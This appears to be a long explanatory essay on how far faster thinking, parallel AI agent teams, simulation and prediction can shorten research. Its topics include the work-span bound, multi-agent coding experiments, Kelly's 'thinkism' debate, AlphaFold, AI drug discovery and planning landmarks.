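A planner that knows its subject can ignore most of the branches. Suppose it predicts each result correctly 90% of the time and prepares only the most likely branch, including whatever follows the tenth test. It gets through all ten tests without waiting only if all ten predictions are right, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. *The Novelty Bottleneck* applies the same arithmetic to a chain of 100 steps, which an agent that performs each step correctly 99% of the time completes correctly in only 36.6% of cases.

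The planner has a 35% chance of getting through all ten tests without a wait, but each wrong prediction adds only one round, after which the planner sets up the rest of the chain again from the point where it went wrong. The ten tests then take 1.9 rounds and about 15 set-ups on average, while preparing every branch takes 62 set-ups to finish in two rounds. Better prediction can therefore replace preparing more branches. At 99% accuracy, the planner gets through without a wait 90% of the time. At 50% accuracy, when it is only guessing, it averages 5.5 rounds and more than 30 set-ups, and it would do better to prepare both results of every second test.

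Faster thinking helps a planner run tests at the same time, even though it doesn't shorten any of them, because predicting the results and designing the set-ups are both thinking. The planner still needs materials, laboratory space and some basis for its predictions, and calculation can supply only so much of that basis.

### The longest dependent chain

Computer scientists who study parallel programs describe the limit on overlapping with two quantities. The work of a program is the time it would take on a single processor. Its span is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. On p processors, a program can finish neither sooner than its span nor sooner than its work divided by p, so no number of processors can give a speed-up greater than

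work / span

This is the work-span bound, and a simple schedule gets close to it. If no processor sits idle while a step is ready to run, the program takes at most work/p + span, which is at most twice the best possible time.

The span of a project is the length of its critical path. The enzyme project has 130 days of work and a critical path of 100 days, so if people think at their usual speed and no step is split up, no number of them can finish more than 1.3 times as fast as one person doing the steps one after another.

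The bound holds for a particular set of steps, as Amdahl's law does, and a different method can have a shorter chain. Addition is the standard example. At school, children add long numbers from right to left because each column may receive a carry from its neighbour, so a sum with 64 columns has a chain of 64 steps. Circuits called carry-lookahead adders shorten the chain. To see how, take 4,736 + 2,265 and look at each column separately:

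- The digits in the units column, 6 and 5, add up to more than nine, so this column sends a carry whatever it receives.
- The tens (3 and 6) and the hundreds (7 and 2) each add up to exactly nine, so they pass on a carry if they receive one.
- The thousands, 4 and 2, add up to less than nine, so this column sends no carry whatever it receives.

Each of these labels depends only on the two digits in its column, so a circuit can work them all out at once. It then merges neighbouring columns into blocks. Like a column, a block sends a carry, passes one on or sends none, so blocks can be merged in the same way. In this sum, the units and tens together send a carry, the hundreds pass it on, and the thousands column becomes 7, giving 7,001. Blocks double in size each round, so with enough circuitry 64 columns take six rounds of merging.

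A label gives what a column will do with or without an incoming carry, so the adder prepares for every possible result. Preparing for every result in the chain of ten tests took 1,023 set-ups, because the number of possible histories doubled with each test. In the adder, however, a block of 32 columns still has one of only three labels. A long chain can shorten like this when the effect of many steps is as easy to describe as the effect of one. Few laboratory projects meet that condition, since what a biologist does in week six may depend on many details of the first five weeks.

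For some problems, nobody knows a method that shortens the chain much. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Many of them, including addition, also have highly parallel methods, which use a number of processors that grows as a fixed power of the size and take a time that grows only as a power of its logarithm. A problem in P is P-complete if a highly parallel procedure can convert every other problem in P into it, so a highly parallel method for any P-complete problem would give one for all of P. One example is working out the output of a circuit of logic gates, where each gate has to wait for the gates that feed it. Another is linear programming, a standard way to allocate scarce resources.

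Most theorists expect that no highly parallel method exists for P-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. The classification also concerns the hardest cases at very large sizes, so a P-complete problem may still run many times faster on many processors. Long chains of calculation delay many thinkers working in parallel, but a single fast thinker is delayed only by chains of slow steps.

### How much parallel research today's tools can absorb

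In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, argues that research as a whole has a limit of this kind. He notes that an economy that doubles all its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as much of everything by doing the same things twice. But a research team that does the same thing twice gets two copies of one paper, and the extra copy is worth almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if they can split the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

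Standard models of economic growth allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but they still assume that enough researchers could advance technology at any speed. Trammell gives the example of doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them run the tests in parallel, but someone would have to build it first.

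He concludes that the effective amount of research is limited by whichever is scarcer: researchers and equipment, or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at once. His example of such technology is Anthropic's software for teams of AI agents. What then happens once AI automates research depends on how quickly this technology improves:

- If it keeps pace with the growth of research effort, progress explodes as the standard models predict.
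- If it improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research effort, progress still explodes, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but the rate doesn't go on rising.

Trammell argues that AI companies could not get enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all. This is the problem of the 1,023 set-ups on a far larger scale. Experiments also have what he calls serial depth. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs without making any single run shorter.

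He cautions that automated researchers might be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share every log, so automation could bring one large jump in how many of them can usefully work together. He also names things his limit does not cover, such as AI systems developing better judgment about which research to do, which in the chain of ten tests would mean better prediction. Most importantly, he has no estimate of how quickly parallelization technology improves, and says the question has barely been studied.

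*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a milder assumption, that a growing population of AI researchers might do the easily divided tasks first, so that each further task is harder to divide. In one version of the model, progress then grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. As in the threshold search, each doubling adds a constant amount to the speed. The speed has no ceiling, but a population a million times larger would gain that amount only about 20 times.

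### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time, to find the point at which extra agents only repeat each other's work. Several groups did something close to this in 2026, mostly with programming tasks.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compared the speed of small teams with the predictions of Amdahl's law. They gave teams of one to five agents 20 short programming jobs, such as writing a function that computes an average. In one version, two of the jobs formed a chain and the other 18 were independent. Other versions had chains of ten and 16 jobs. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

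The researchers computed their bound by treating the chain as Amdahl's serial share. This is too strict, because the other agents can do independent jobs while one agent works through the chain. With a chain of ten, two agents could finish in half the time, a speed-up of 2, where Amdahl's formula allows 1.33. If all jobs take equally long, the bounds for five agents are:

| Longest chain | Amdahl's bound | Work-span bound |
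|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 jobs | 3.6 | 5 |
| 10 of 20 jobs | 1.7 | 2 |
| 16 of 20 jobs | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The teams usually did worse than either bound. When a program assigned the jobs beforehand, the typical speed-up on the mostly independent version was 2.19. This was significantly below Amdahl's bound, though teams of Claude agents taken alone were not significantly below it. On the version with the longest chain, the average speed-up was 1.13, and the teams processed 5.8 times as much text as a single agent. The median speed-up across all versions was 1.36.

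When the agents chose their own jobs, the median speed-up fell to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent alone. Agents edited the same file at the same moment, rewrote each other's work and started jobs before the jobs they depended on were finished. Idle agents sent encouraging messages to their teammates. The one advantage was that agents spent less time waiting for the slowest member of the team.

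These losses come from coordination, which the work-span bound leaves out. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) models the time for a group of independent jobs as the time of the slowest job, plus the time workers spend rediscovering what the coordinating agent already knew, plus the time spent making their results fit together. Running the jobs in parallel saves time only if that sum is less than the time for doing them in turn. The system estimates both times before it starts, gives every worker a copy of the coordinator's conversation, and settles shared conventions, such as names and formats, in advance. On nine tasks it finished 2.6 times faster on average than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which is a small example of parallelization technology raising the limit.

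Other teams produced better results without saving time. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) used ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing its source code. Teams with four or five workers scored higher than one agent but took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long and cost three to seven times as much. The quickest teams had a lead agent that kept working while its workers ran. With little guidance, these leads often acted on partial results or stopped before the workers had finished, and they scored about six points lower than leads that waited. Starting a later step early has the same risk in a laboratory. Workers helped most with planning, when each could probe a different part of the working copy, while adding more workers to write code soon stopped helping.

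Much larger teams did save time in *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), which ran between one and 1,024 agents without a coordinator on the hardest ProgramBench tasks. One task was to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. Eight agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 90-minute check, 32 agents by the 60-minute check and 128 agents by the 30-minute check, so 16 times as many agents cut the time to about a third. A single agent was still below 30% after two hours. After six hours it had passed 34%, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. The gains shrank as the teams grew, with the last eightfold increase adding four points. The larger teams also worked out their own procedures for checking and merging each other's code, so they supplied some of their own parallelization technology.

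Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks. On all four, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten, with only the best result kept, beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%, because separate teams try different things and the best of many attempts is better than the average one. But that gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each added attempt helps less. In one comparison, parallel work did replace serial time. Doubling an agent's session from six hours to 12 raised its average score on a machine-learning task from 52.0 to 52.7, while adding a second agent for the same six hours raised it by 5.4 points.

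A more capable agent sometimes makes helpers unnecessary. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports that letting an agent delegate to helpers raised its score on randomly chosen tasks by one to five points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with helpers. With short instructions to probe the original program before writing any code, it passed 75% alone. Most of what the helpers contributed was checking, which a more capable agent does unprompted. The later GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and helpers added two points.

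When agents run experiments, the equipment also matters. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents finished short AI training experiments 2.18 times as fast with four GPUs (the chips that train AI models) as with one. By Amdahl's formula, this implies that about 28% of the single-GPU time was not divided among the GPUs, which would limit the speedup to 3.6 times however many were added. That part was mostly the agents' reasoning and file handling, so a faster thinker would come closer to the full fourfold gain. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel brought no gain on a similar training task but helped on three other tasks.

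*CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system with more than a thousand agent sessions that seemed to be limited by its rate of reliable measurements. About five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time. Each request reserved a GPU for the whole job, including compiling, which runs on an ordinary processor. As with the split of step C in the enzyme project, the engineers took out of the slow step the part that did not need to be there, in this case the compiling. They made several smaller changes at the same time, and the system then tested 3.6 times as many candidate programs an hour on the same GPUs. They have not yet varied the number of agents to test the limit directly.

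## Replacing slow tests with thinking

Overlapping the enzyme team's two slow steps cuts the wait from 40 days to 25. Overlapping can't shorten it further because the cells still have to grow once. To finish sooner, the team would have to learn what the enzyme does from a shorter test or without a test.

### Kelly's objection and two replies

Kevin Kelly argued against the hope that thinking could replace slow tests in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium. He was responding to a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and two days later receives the parts of a machine that assembles itself. Kelly calls this a confusion between intelligence and work.

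Kelly argues that some discoveries require new data. Nobody could work out how a cell ages by reading everything that biologists have published, he says, because the answer isn't there. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. As he puts it, "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data." He also argues that collecting data takes time. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because metabolism runs at its own rate. A simulated cell could run faster, but somebody would have to check it against real cells, which run at their normal speed. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery but denies that the results could be instant.

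A blog post in reply, *Think Twice* (2013), examines how much a mind can conclude from the data it already has. Its best evidence is that people had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone built a microscope good enough to see cells. It also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of 42 pixels, or about 168 bits. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the participants already knew Napoleon's face, and picking one face out of 5,000 familiar ones requires only about 12 bits. Kelly's examples are more like learning a face that nobody has seen, which is a different problem.

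The post then suggests speeding up the experiments themselves, for example by making them smaller. Instead of dropping weights from a tower, a physicist could drop a grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber. This works when an experiment's duration depends on its size. A chemical diffuses across a tenth of the distance in about a hundredth of the time, but a cell doesn't divide any sooner in a smaller dish.

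Yudkowsky and Soares answer the same objection on the website of their book, under the heading *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They accept that a fast mind would still have to wait for some results, but they argue that a planner can often trade thinking for tests:

- Earlier observations may already contain the answer.
- Another test may be just as reliable and quicker.
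- Many quick, unreliable tests may together match one slow, reliable test.
- One complicated experiment may answer several questions, if the planner can afford the work of untangling the results.
- The planner may be able to build something that runs the tests faster, such as a single bacterium that makes every drug on a list.
- It may be able to skip the test by building a device that works whichever answer is true.

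They point out that people already trade testing against thinking. Programmers try things out constantly because a trial takes almost no time or effort, while the designers of a space probe think for years before they launch it. So the balance between thinking and testing can change, though probe designers also shake, heat and freeze their hardware on the ground before they trust it.

### What Einstein could know before 1919

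The main example on the website is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. During the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun to measure how much its gravity bent their light. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that waiting for the eclipse did not delay any real progress, because careful thinkers already knew from Mercury's orbit that the theory was right.

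Mercury's orbit was strong evidence for Einstein's theory of general relativity. The point where the orbit comes closest to the Sun creeps forward, and the pull of the other planets explains all but about 43 arcseconds (43/3,600 of a degree) of this movement per century. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy since 1859 and had suggested that an unseen planet or dust near the Sun might cause it. In November 1915 Einstein calculated the 43 arcseconds from his theory, which had no number he could adjust to fit. The match counted much less in favour of an unseen planet, because astronomers could choose whatever mass gave the right answer. The existing observations of Mercury also ruled out the most serious rival theory, by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, which predicted that the orbit would creep backwards.

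Einstein also corrected a mistake without waiting for data. In 1911 he had calculated from an unfinished version of the theory that the Sun would bend starlight by a little under 0.9 arcseconds. The finished theory doubled this to 1.75. Astronomers tried to measure the bending at an eclipse in 1914, but clouds and the outbreak of war stopped them, so he found the error by thinking. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theory waited eight years for its test. That is the time since the 1911 calculation; the finished theory waited three and a half.)

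Mercury could not settle everything, however. Physicists later described a large family of possible theories of gravity using two numbers, β and γ, which both equal 1 in Einstein's theory. In this family,

Mercury's unexplained movement = 43 × (2 + 2γ − β)/3 arcseconds a century

bending of starlight at the Sun's edge = 1.75 × (1 + γ)/2 arcseconds

A theory with γ = 0 and β = −1 gives Mercury exactly 43 arcseconds but bends light half as much as Einstein's. Someone with only the Mercury data could think forever and have no reason to choose one theory over the other, except that one seemed more natural. The eclipse could distinguish them because it allowed astronomers to measure the bending of light. Two sets of photographs gave 1.61 and 1.98 arcseconds, both closer to Einstein's 1.75 than to half that. A third gave about 0.9, but the astronomers set it aside because heat had apparently spoiled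 the telescope's focus. The agreement was therefore rougher than the website's "precisely" suggests.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested the theory in under a day by comparing clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. Clocks on GPS satellites do gain about 38 microseconds a day. But Nordström's theory predicts the same gain, so this test would have confirmed only what the two theories had in common.

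The general rule comes from probability theory:

odds on theory A over theory B afterwards = odds before × (probability of the data under A / probability of the data under B)

If both theories give the data the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Thinking can still help by finding a test on which the theories disagree. Suppose the enzyme team has two explanations for a weak enzyme. Both predict half strength at 30 °C, but at 60 °C one predicts no activity and the other predicts no change. One careful test at 60 °C will tell them apart, which no number of repeats at 30 °C could do.

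*Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. That is possible when most of the thousand were poor choices, but choosing better can only reduce the number of tests so far. Finding a threshold among a million doses can take 20 yes-or-no tests, however well the thinker chooses them.

### Simulation

A simulation calculates what a test would show, using the laws that govern the thing under test. Engineers already train robot control software this way, in a simulated world, before it runs a real machine. Nobody knows the laws of a whole cell well enough for the enzyme team to trust a simulation without checking it, and Kelly is right that checking a simulated cell takes as long as growing a real one. But the team has to check the simulation only once. If it passes, the team can skip the 25 days for the next hundred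 enzymes, as long as they resemble the ones in the check.

Knowing the laws of a chaotic system is not enough to predict it far ahead, because a tiny error in the starting measurements keeps doubling. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately would extend the forecast by about 20 days, since the error would need about ten doublings to grow back to its old size. The real gain would be smaller, because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. Faster thinking does not make the measurements more accurate, but a planner can avoid depending on a long forecast. Spacecraft navigators, for example, measure a probe's course and correct it as it flies. Each correction has to wait for a new measurement, so this plan has more serial dependence than one that relied on a forecast.

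Some simulations are also inherently slow. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that the motion of many interacting bodies must be predicted largely step by step, so extra processors cannot shorten the calculation much. Billiard balls bouncing off walls and each other can in principle carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for predicting their motion would be a shortcut for every computation. As with P-complete problems, the argument rests on an unproven belief about parallel methods and covers only the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues also note that an approximate answer may be easy to compute in parallel.

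Simulating molecules is a practical example. A typical simulation moves the atoms forward by two femtoseconds at a time (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps. If each step takes a computer ten microseconds, the simulation takes 58 days, longer than it takes to grow the cells. More processors can divide up the atoms within a step, but they can't start a step until the previous one has finished.

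### Protein structures

Protein structure prediction, the part of Kelly's scenario that has come closest to happening, succeeded by avoiding this kind of simulation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. To find the shape by X-ray crystallography, researchers make the protein, purify it, crystallize it, fire X-rays at the crystals and calculate the shape from the resulting pattern. This can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Trying the possible shapes on a computer is hopeless, since a chain of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ of them.

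AlphaFold2, released by Google DeepMind in 2021, predicts protein structures using patterns in data that people had already collected. Biologists had sequenced a vast number of proteins from many species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together. AlphaFold2 also learned from the structures that laboratories had worked out since the 1970s. Before AlphaFold, the best entries in the field's regular blind test rarely scored above 40 out of 100. AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90, which the assessors regard as about as good as an experiment. Laboratories had solved roughly 130,000 distinct structures in five decades, and by July 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

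For a biologist who only needs the approximate shape of a natural protein, an AlphaFold prediction can replace every laboratory step. Yet Hill and Stein find that researchers went on publishing experimental structures at almost the same rate in the three years after AlphaFold's release. Many use the predictions in their experiments. X-ray patterns don't record everything needed to calculate a shape, so researchers fill the gap with a rough starting model. Without a similar known structure, they often had to prepare extra crystals containing heavy atoms. Among proteins with no similar solved structure, the share for which researchers used a starting model rose by 21 percentage points, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the same study. By the end of the period, more than half of those structures were solved starting from an AlphaFold model. Researchers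 still have to make the protein and grow the first crystal. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in science, describes how researchers combined experiment and prediction to determine the structure of Pfs48/45, a protein that the malaria parasite needs to develop inside mosquitoes.

The steady number of experiments doesn't prove that they are all necessary. Hill and Stein point out that established scientists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for. Google DeepMind (2025) cites a more favourable result, that researchers who use AlphaFold2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. The figure comes from *AI in Science* (2025), a study by David Ampudia Vicente and George Richardson for the Innovation Growth Lab, which acknowledges support from Google DeepMind but kept control of the analysis. The study measures an association, so AlphaFold users might have submitted more structures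 anyway. Hill and Stein cite other work showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

The effect on later steps is a better test of how much waiting AlphaFold removed. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before 2021 with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group grew by 16% to 25% relative to the second, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. One laboratory studying fertilisation in zebrafish used predictions to propose that three sperm proteins join up to recognise a protein on the egg. The biologists used this proposal to decide which experiments to run, and the results confirmed it.

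Early drug research on the newly predicted proteins did not increase, though that estimate is imprecise and leaves out work that companies never publish. Before chemists look for a drug that binds to a protein, biologists have to show that the protein matters in a disease, usually with experiments on cells and animals. Hill and Stein think this requirement is the most likely reason for the lack of an increase, and that drug research may follow once biologists have done those experiments.

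### Time saved in drug discovery

Companies report large time savings in finding a molecule to test in people. In CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic*, Novo Nordisk says AI has cut the number of rounds of designing, making and testing new molecules from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four. Together these changes cut the total from about 64 weeks to 12. Shorter rounds alone would have cut it to about 32 weeks, and the rest of the saving comes from doing fewer rounds. Mint's *The quest to use AI to help find new drugs* reports that Recursion, a company that trains AI on images of cells, designed a cancer drug in about 18 months, compared with an industry average of about four years.

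The best-known case is rentosertib, a lung disease treatment. AI identified its target and designed its molecule. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that going from target to candidate took 18 months, compared with three to four years by older methods. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, still makes and tests between 60 and 200 molecules for a typical drug, according to Al Ittihad's *Accelerating the Development of New Drugs with the Help of AI*. The company's chief executive credits part of the saving to China's research infrastructure, costs and regulation. These are all companies' own figures, compared with industry averages. A longer review, also called *AI in Drug Discovery*, estimates that AI may shorten the early stages by 30% to 70%.

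Trials in people have not become shorter. Rentosertib's final-stage trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and treat them for 52 weeks. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives an average of 10.8 years for the three phases of trials. If the design stage falls from four years to 18 months and the trials don't change, the total falls from 14.8 years to 12.3, a 1.2-fold speed-up. If design took no time at all, the speed-up would be 1.4-fold.

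Development times across the industry rose in 2025 to match their longest of the past decade. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, attributes this to longer trials, in which slow enrolment played a large part, and to longer gaps between trials. Neither is a biological limit, so a better plan might shorten both.

Better thinking could also save time by helping a company pick a better drug and avoid spending years testing a bad one. Roland reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs at small companies got through phase I, which mainly tests safety, a much higher share than for comparable drugs. In phase II, where researchers first look closely at whether a drug works, the two groups did about equally well. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a higher phase II success rate for AI drugs, 45% against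 29% for the industry, but from limited data. Even the phase I gain may not be due to better thinking. The cancer review cites critics who say that most AI-derived drugs act on well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely.

Occasionally a calculation replaces a whole trial. Sanofi says an AI-based analysis let it skip a dose-finding study for an asthma drug, saving at least a year.

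### Quick proxies for slow outcomes

A planner that can't skip a test may still be able to measure something that changes sooner. If the enzyme team wants to know whether its enzyme survives a year in storage, it can keep some of it warm. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 °C rise, so samples kept 30 °C warmer age a year in about 46 days. The estimate will be wrong if the heat does damage that never happens at room temperature, such as unfolding the enzyme. To check for this, the team has to compare the warm samples with samples that spent a full year on the shelf.

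In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, drugs that improved a proxy for survival increased deaths. Patients who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. The trial enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed, and gave about 750 of them one of two such drugs and about 750 a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 on the placebo.

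To use a three-month measurement in place of five-year survival, researchers need records of both from patients who had a similar treatment at least five years ago. If the records exist, a fast thinker can check the short measurement against survival almost at once, because the five years have already passed. If nobody took the three-month measurement at the time, or the new drug works in a new way, the first reliable check takes five years.

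Some companies now use simulated drug trials, which take a month or less, as a proxy for real ones, which take years. *AI companies run virtual drug trials to predict failures*, a report on the news site Emirates 24/7, describes one such company, BioinvestGPT, which gave Reuters its forecasts for several large trials before the results were known. It was right about five of six and wrong about pelacarsen, a Novartis heart drug. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 11% of the time, so the record is encouraging but too short to rely on.

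An unreliable proxy can still help a team choose what to test. Suppose that ten of 100 candidate enzymes work, and that a quick calculation classifies each one correctly 90% of the time. It passes nine of the ten good enzymes and nine of the 90 bad ones, so half of those that pass are good. If a team tests candidates one after another, the calculation reduces the average number of slow tests needed to find a good one from about ten to about two. At 25 days a test, that shortens the search from about 250 days to about 50. A team that can test all 100 at once finishes in 25 days either way, so the calculation saves it money but no time.

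### Needing data and needing time

Kelly's examples mix two kinds of delay. Physicists need a collider to get data, while a biologist who studies ageing also has to wait for something to age. A need for data can be large without being slow to meet.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a mint's coins are fair or land heads 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias, with a 5% risk of wrongly calling fair coins biased, they need about 194 tosses. Thinking harder will not give the same assurance from 50 tosses, but 194 people can each toss one of the mint's coins at the same time and finish the test in a few seconds.

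| Chance of heads if the coins are biased | Tosses needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Thinking helps when it leads to a test in which the difference is larger, as with the enzyme at 60 °C. An experiment that raised the chance from 60% to 80% would need about a tenth of the data.

Medical researchers can sometimes shorten a trial by enrolling more patients. If patients' risk of a heart attack stays the same from year to year, 1,000 patients followed for one year will have about as many heart attacks as 200 followed for five. But if a side effect takes three years to develop, a one-year trial will miss it however many patients join.

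## Steps that no plan can avoid

Even if the enzyme team overlaps its steps, orders parts early and replaces some tests with calculation, it may still have to wait 25 days for cells to grow. Nobody can tell from the current plan alone whether this wait is unavoidable, because an unavoidable step appears in every plan that reaches the goal with the available actions, including plans nobody has thought of. Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that search for plans, have defined such steps precisely and call them landmarks.

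### Landmarks

*Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can be taken, and it makes some facts true and others false. A planning task consists of the available actions, the facts true at the start and the goal facts. A plan is any sequence of actions that ends with all the goal facts true, and a landmark is a fact that is true at some point during every plan. *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) also uses the term for an action that every plan contains.

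Suppose the enzyme team can get a sample of its enzyme only by growing cells that carry the gene. Then "the cells have grown" is a landmark, because every measurement needs a sample and every sample needs the cells. Hoffmann and colleagues' program finds landmarks in much the same way, by working back from the goal and looking for preconditions that all the relevant actions share.

Adding an action to the list can remove a landmark. For example, some suppliers sell a cell extract that makes protein from DNA in a test tube within hours. A team that can buy it has a plan that doesn't require growing cells, so "the cells have grown" is no longer a landmark. The team must still either grow cells or get the extract. Planning researchers call this a disjunctive landmark, which *The LAMA Planner* (2014) defines as a set of facts, at least one of which must become true in every plan.

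Hoffmann and colleagues describe the same effect in transport problems. If there is only one ferry, every parcel that crosses the river must at some point be on it. With several vehicles, no particular one appears in every plan. In a problem about planetary rovers, their program found no landmarks worth using when there were several rovers, so they ran their tests with one.

Adding an action leaves all the old plans available. If one of those plans did not need a certain fact, it still doesn't, so new actions can remove landmarks but cannot create them. For the same reason, a new tool can lower the time floor but never raise it. Losing an action can create landmarks and raise the time floor. For example, if the only supplier of cell extract closes, growing cells becomes a landmark again.

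A goal can have a minimum time even if each step can be avoided. If a team can get its sample either by ordering an extract that takes 20 days to arrive or by growing cells for 25 days, it can avoid either wait but can't have the sample in less than 20 days. Finding an alternative to every slow step is therefore little evidence against the fixed-plan limit until somebody checks how long the alternatives take.

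The definition also makes every fact a landmark when no plan reaches the goal, because there is no plan for the fact to be missing from. Nobody has a plan for stopping human ageing, so the claim that every such plan includes a 40-year trial may be true only in this empty sense.

### Proving a claim about every plan

One can test whether a step is unavoidable by removing every action that performs it and checking whether any plan still reaches the goal. If one does, the step is avoidable. Proving that none does is itself a planning problem.

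Hoffmann and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and most theorists expect that no method solves all of them quickly. *The More the Merrier?!* notes that deciding whether a plan exists at all is equally hard, and that practical programs therefore look for only some landmarks.

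This result is about the worst cases. In many real problems, a landmark is easy to find by working back from the goal if the list of actions is complete. A planning program has a complete list because a programmer wrote it, but laboratory staff can list only the methods they know about.

Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a review of the limits to faster computing, mentions a computer science proof that depends on which steps are allowed. Any method that sorts items by comparing them in pairs needs a minimum number of comparisons, which for a million exam papers is about 18.5 million in the worst case. The proof doesn't cover methods that sort without comparing. If the marks run from 0 to 100, a clerk can put each paper on one of 101 piles and finish after a million placements.

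Knowing a landmark can also help a planner. If every plan needs a sample of the chemical that the enzyme acts on, the enzyme team can order it on the first day, before choosing a plan. Hoffmann and colleagues tested using landmarks to divide a large task into small ones. One planning program solved seven of 120 parcel-delivery tasks within the time limit without landmarks, and all 120 with them. Its plans were about a fifth longer with landmarks on the tasks it could solve both ways.

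### Limits set by physics

Outside a planning program, people usually can't prove from a list of possible actions that a step is unavoidable, so they appeal to a physical law, the pace of a natural process, information that doesn't exist yet, the need for someone else's consent, or a stock that takes time to build up. These reasons differ in strength, and sometimes the step is needed only for a narrower goal than the one the planner cares about.

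The strongest reason is that nothing travels faster than light. A question sent from Earth to Mars cannot bring back an answer in less than about six minutes when the planets are closest, or about 45 minutes when they are farthest apart. Sandberg points out that communication on Earth is already close to this limit. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of the speed of light, so a message to the far side of the planet and back takes about a fifth of a second. Even at the speed of light, a signal following the surface would need about 0.13 seconds for the round trip. A fifth of a second would feel like two days to a mind that runs a million times faster than a person's.

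Anyone steering a Mars rover from Earth has to wait for signals to travel between the planets in every exchange. If the aim is to drill in a good place, the planner can run on a computer inside the rover and drill without asking anyone. Scientists on Earth still wait at least three minutes for the results, but only once. A different plan can reduce the number of messages, but not the time each signal takes to travel.

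Physics also limits how quickly an instrument can measure something. Light from a faint star arrives as separate photons at random moments, so a count of 100 photons is uncertain by about 10% and a count of 10,000 by about 1%. If a telescope collects 100 photons a second, an astronomer who wants 1% precision has to wait 100 seconds, however fast the electronics are. A mirror with ten times the area would cut the wait to ten seconds. More generally, Sandberg explains that a sensor that takes more samples per second collects less energy in each, until the signal is lost in noise. Sandberg adds that large machines respond more slowly than small ones, so fast computing helps small devices close at hand more than large, distant ones.

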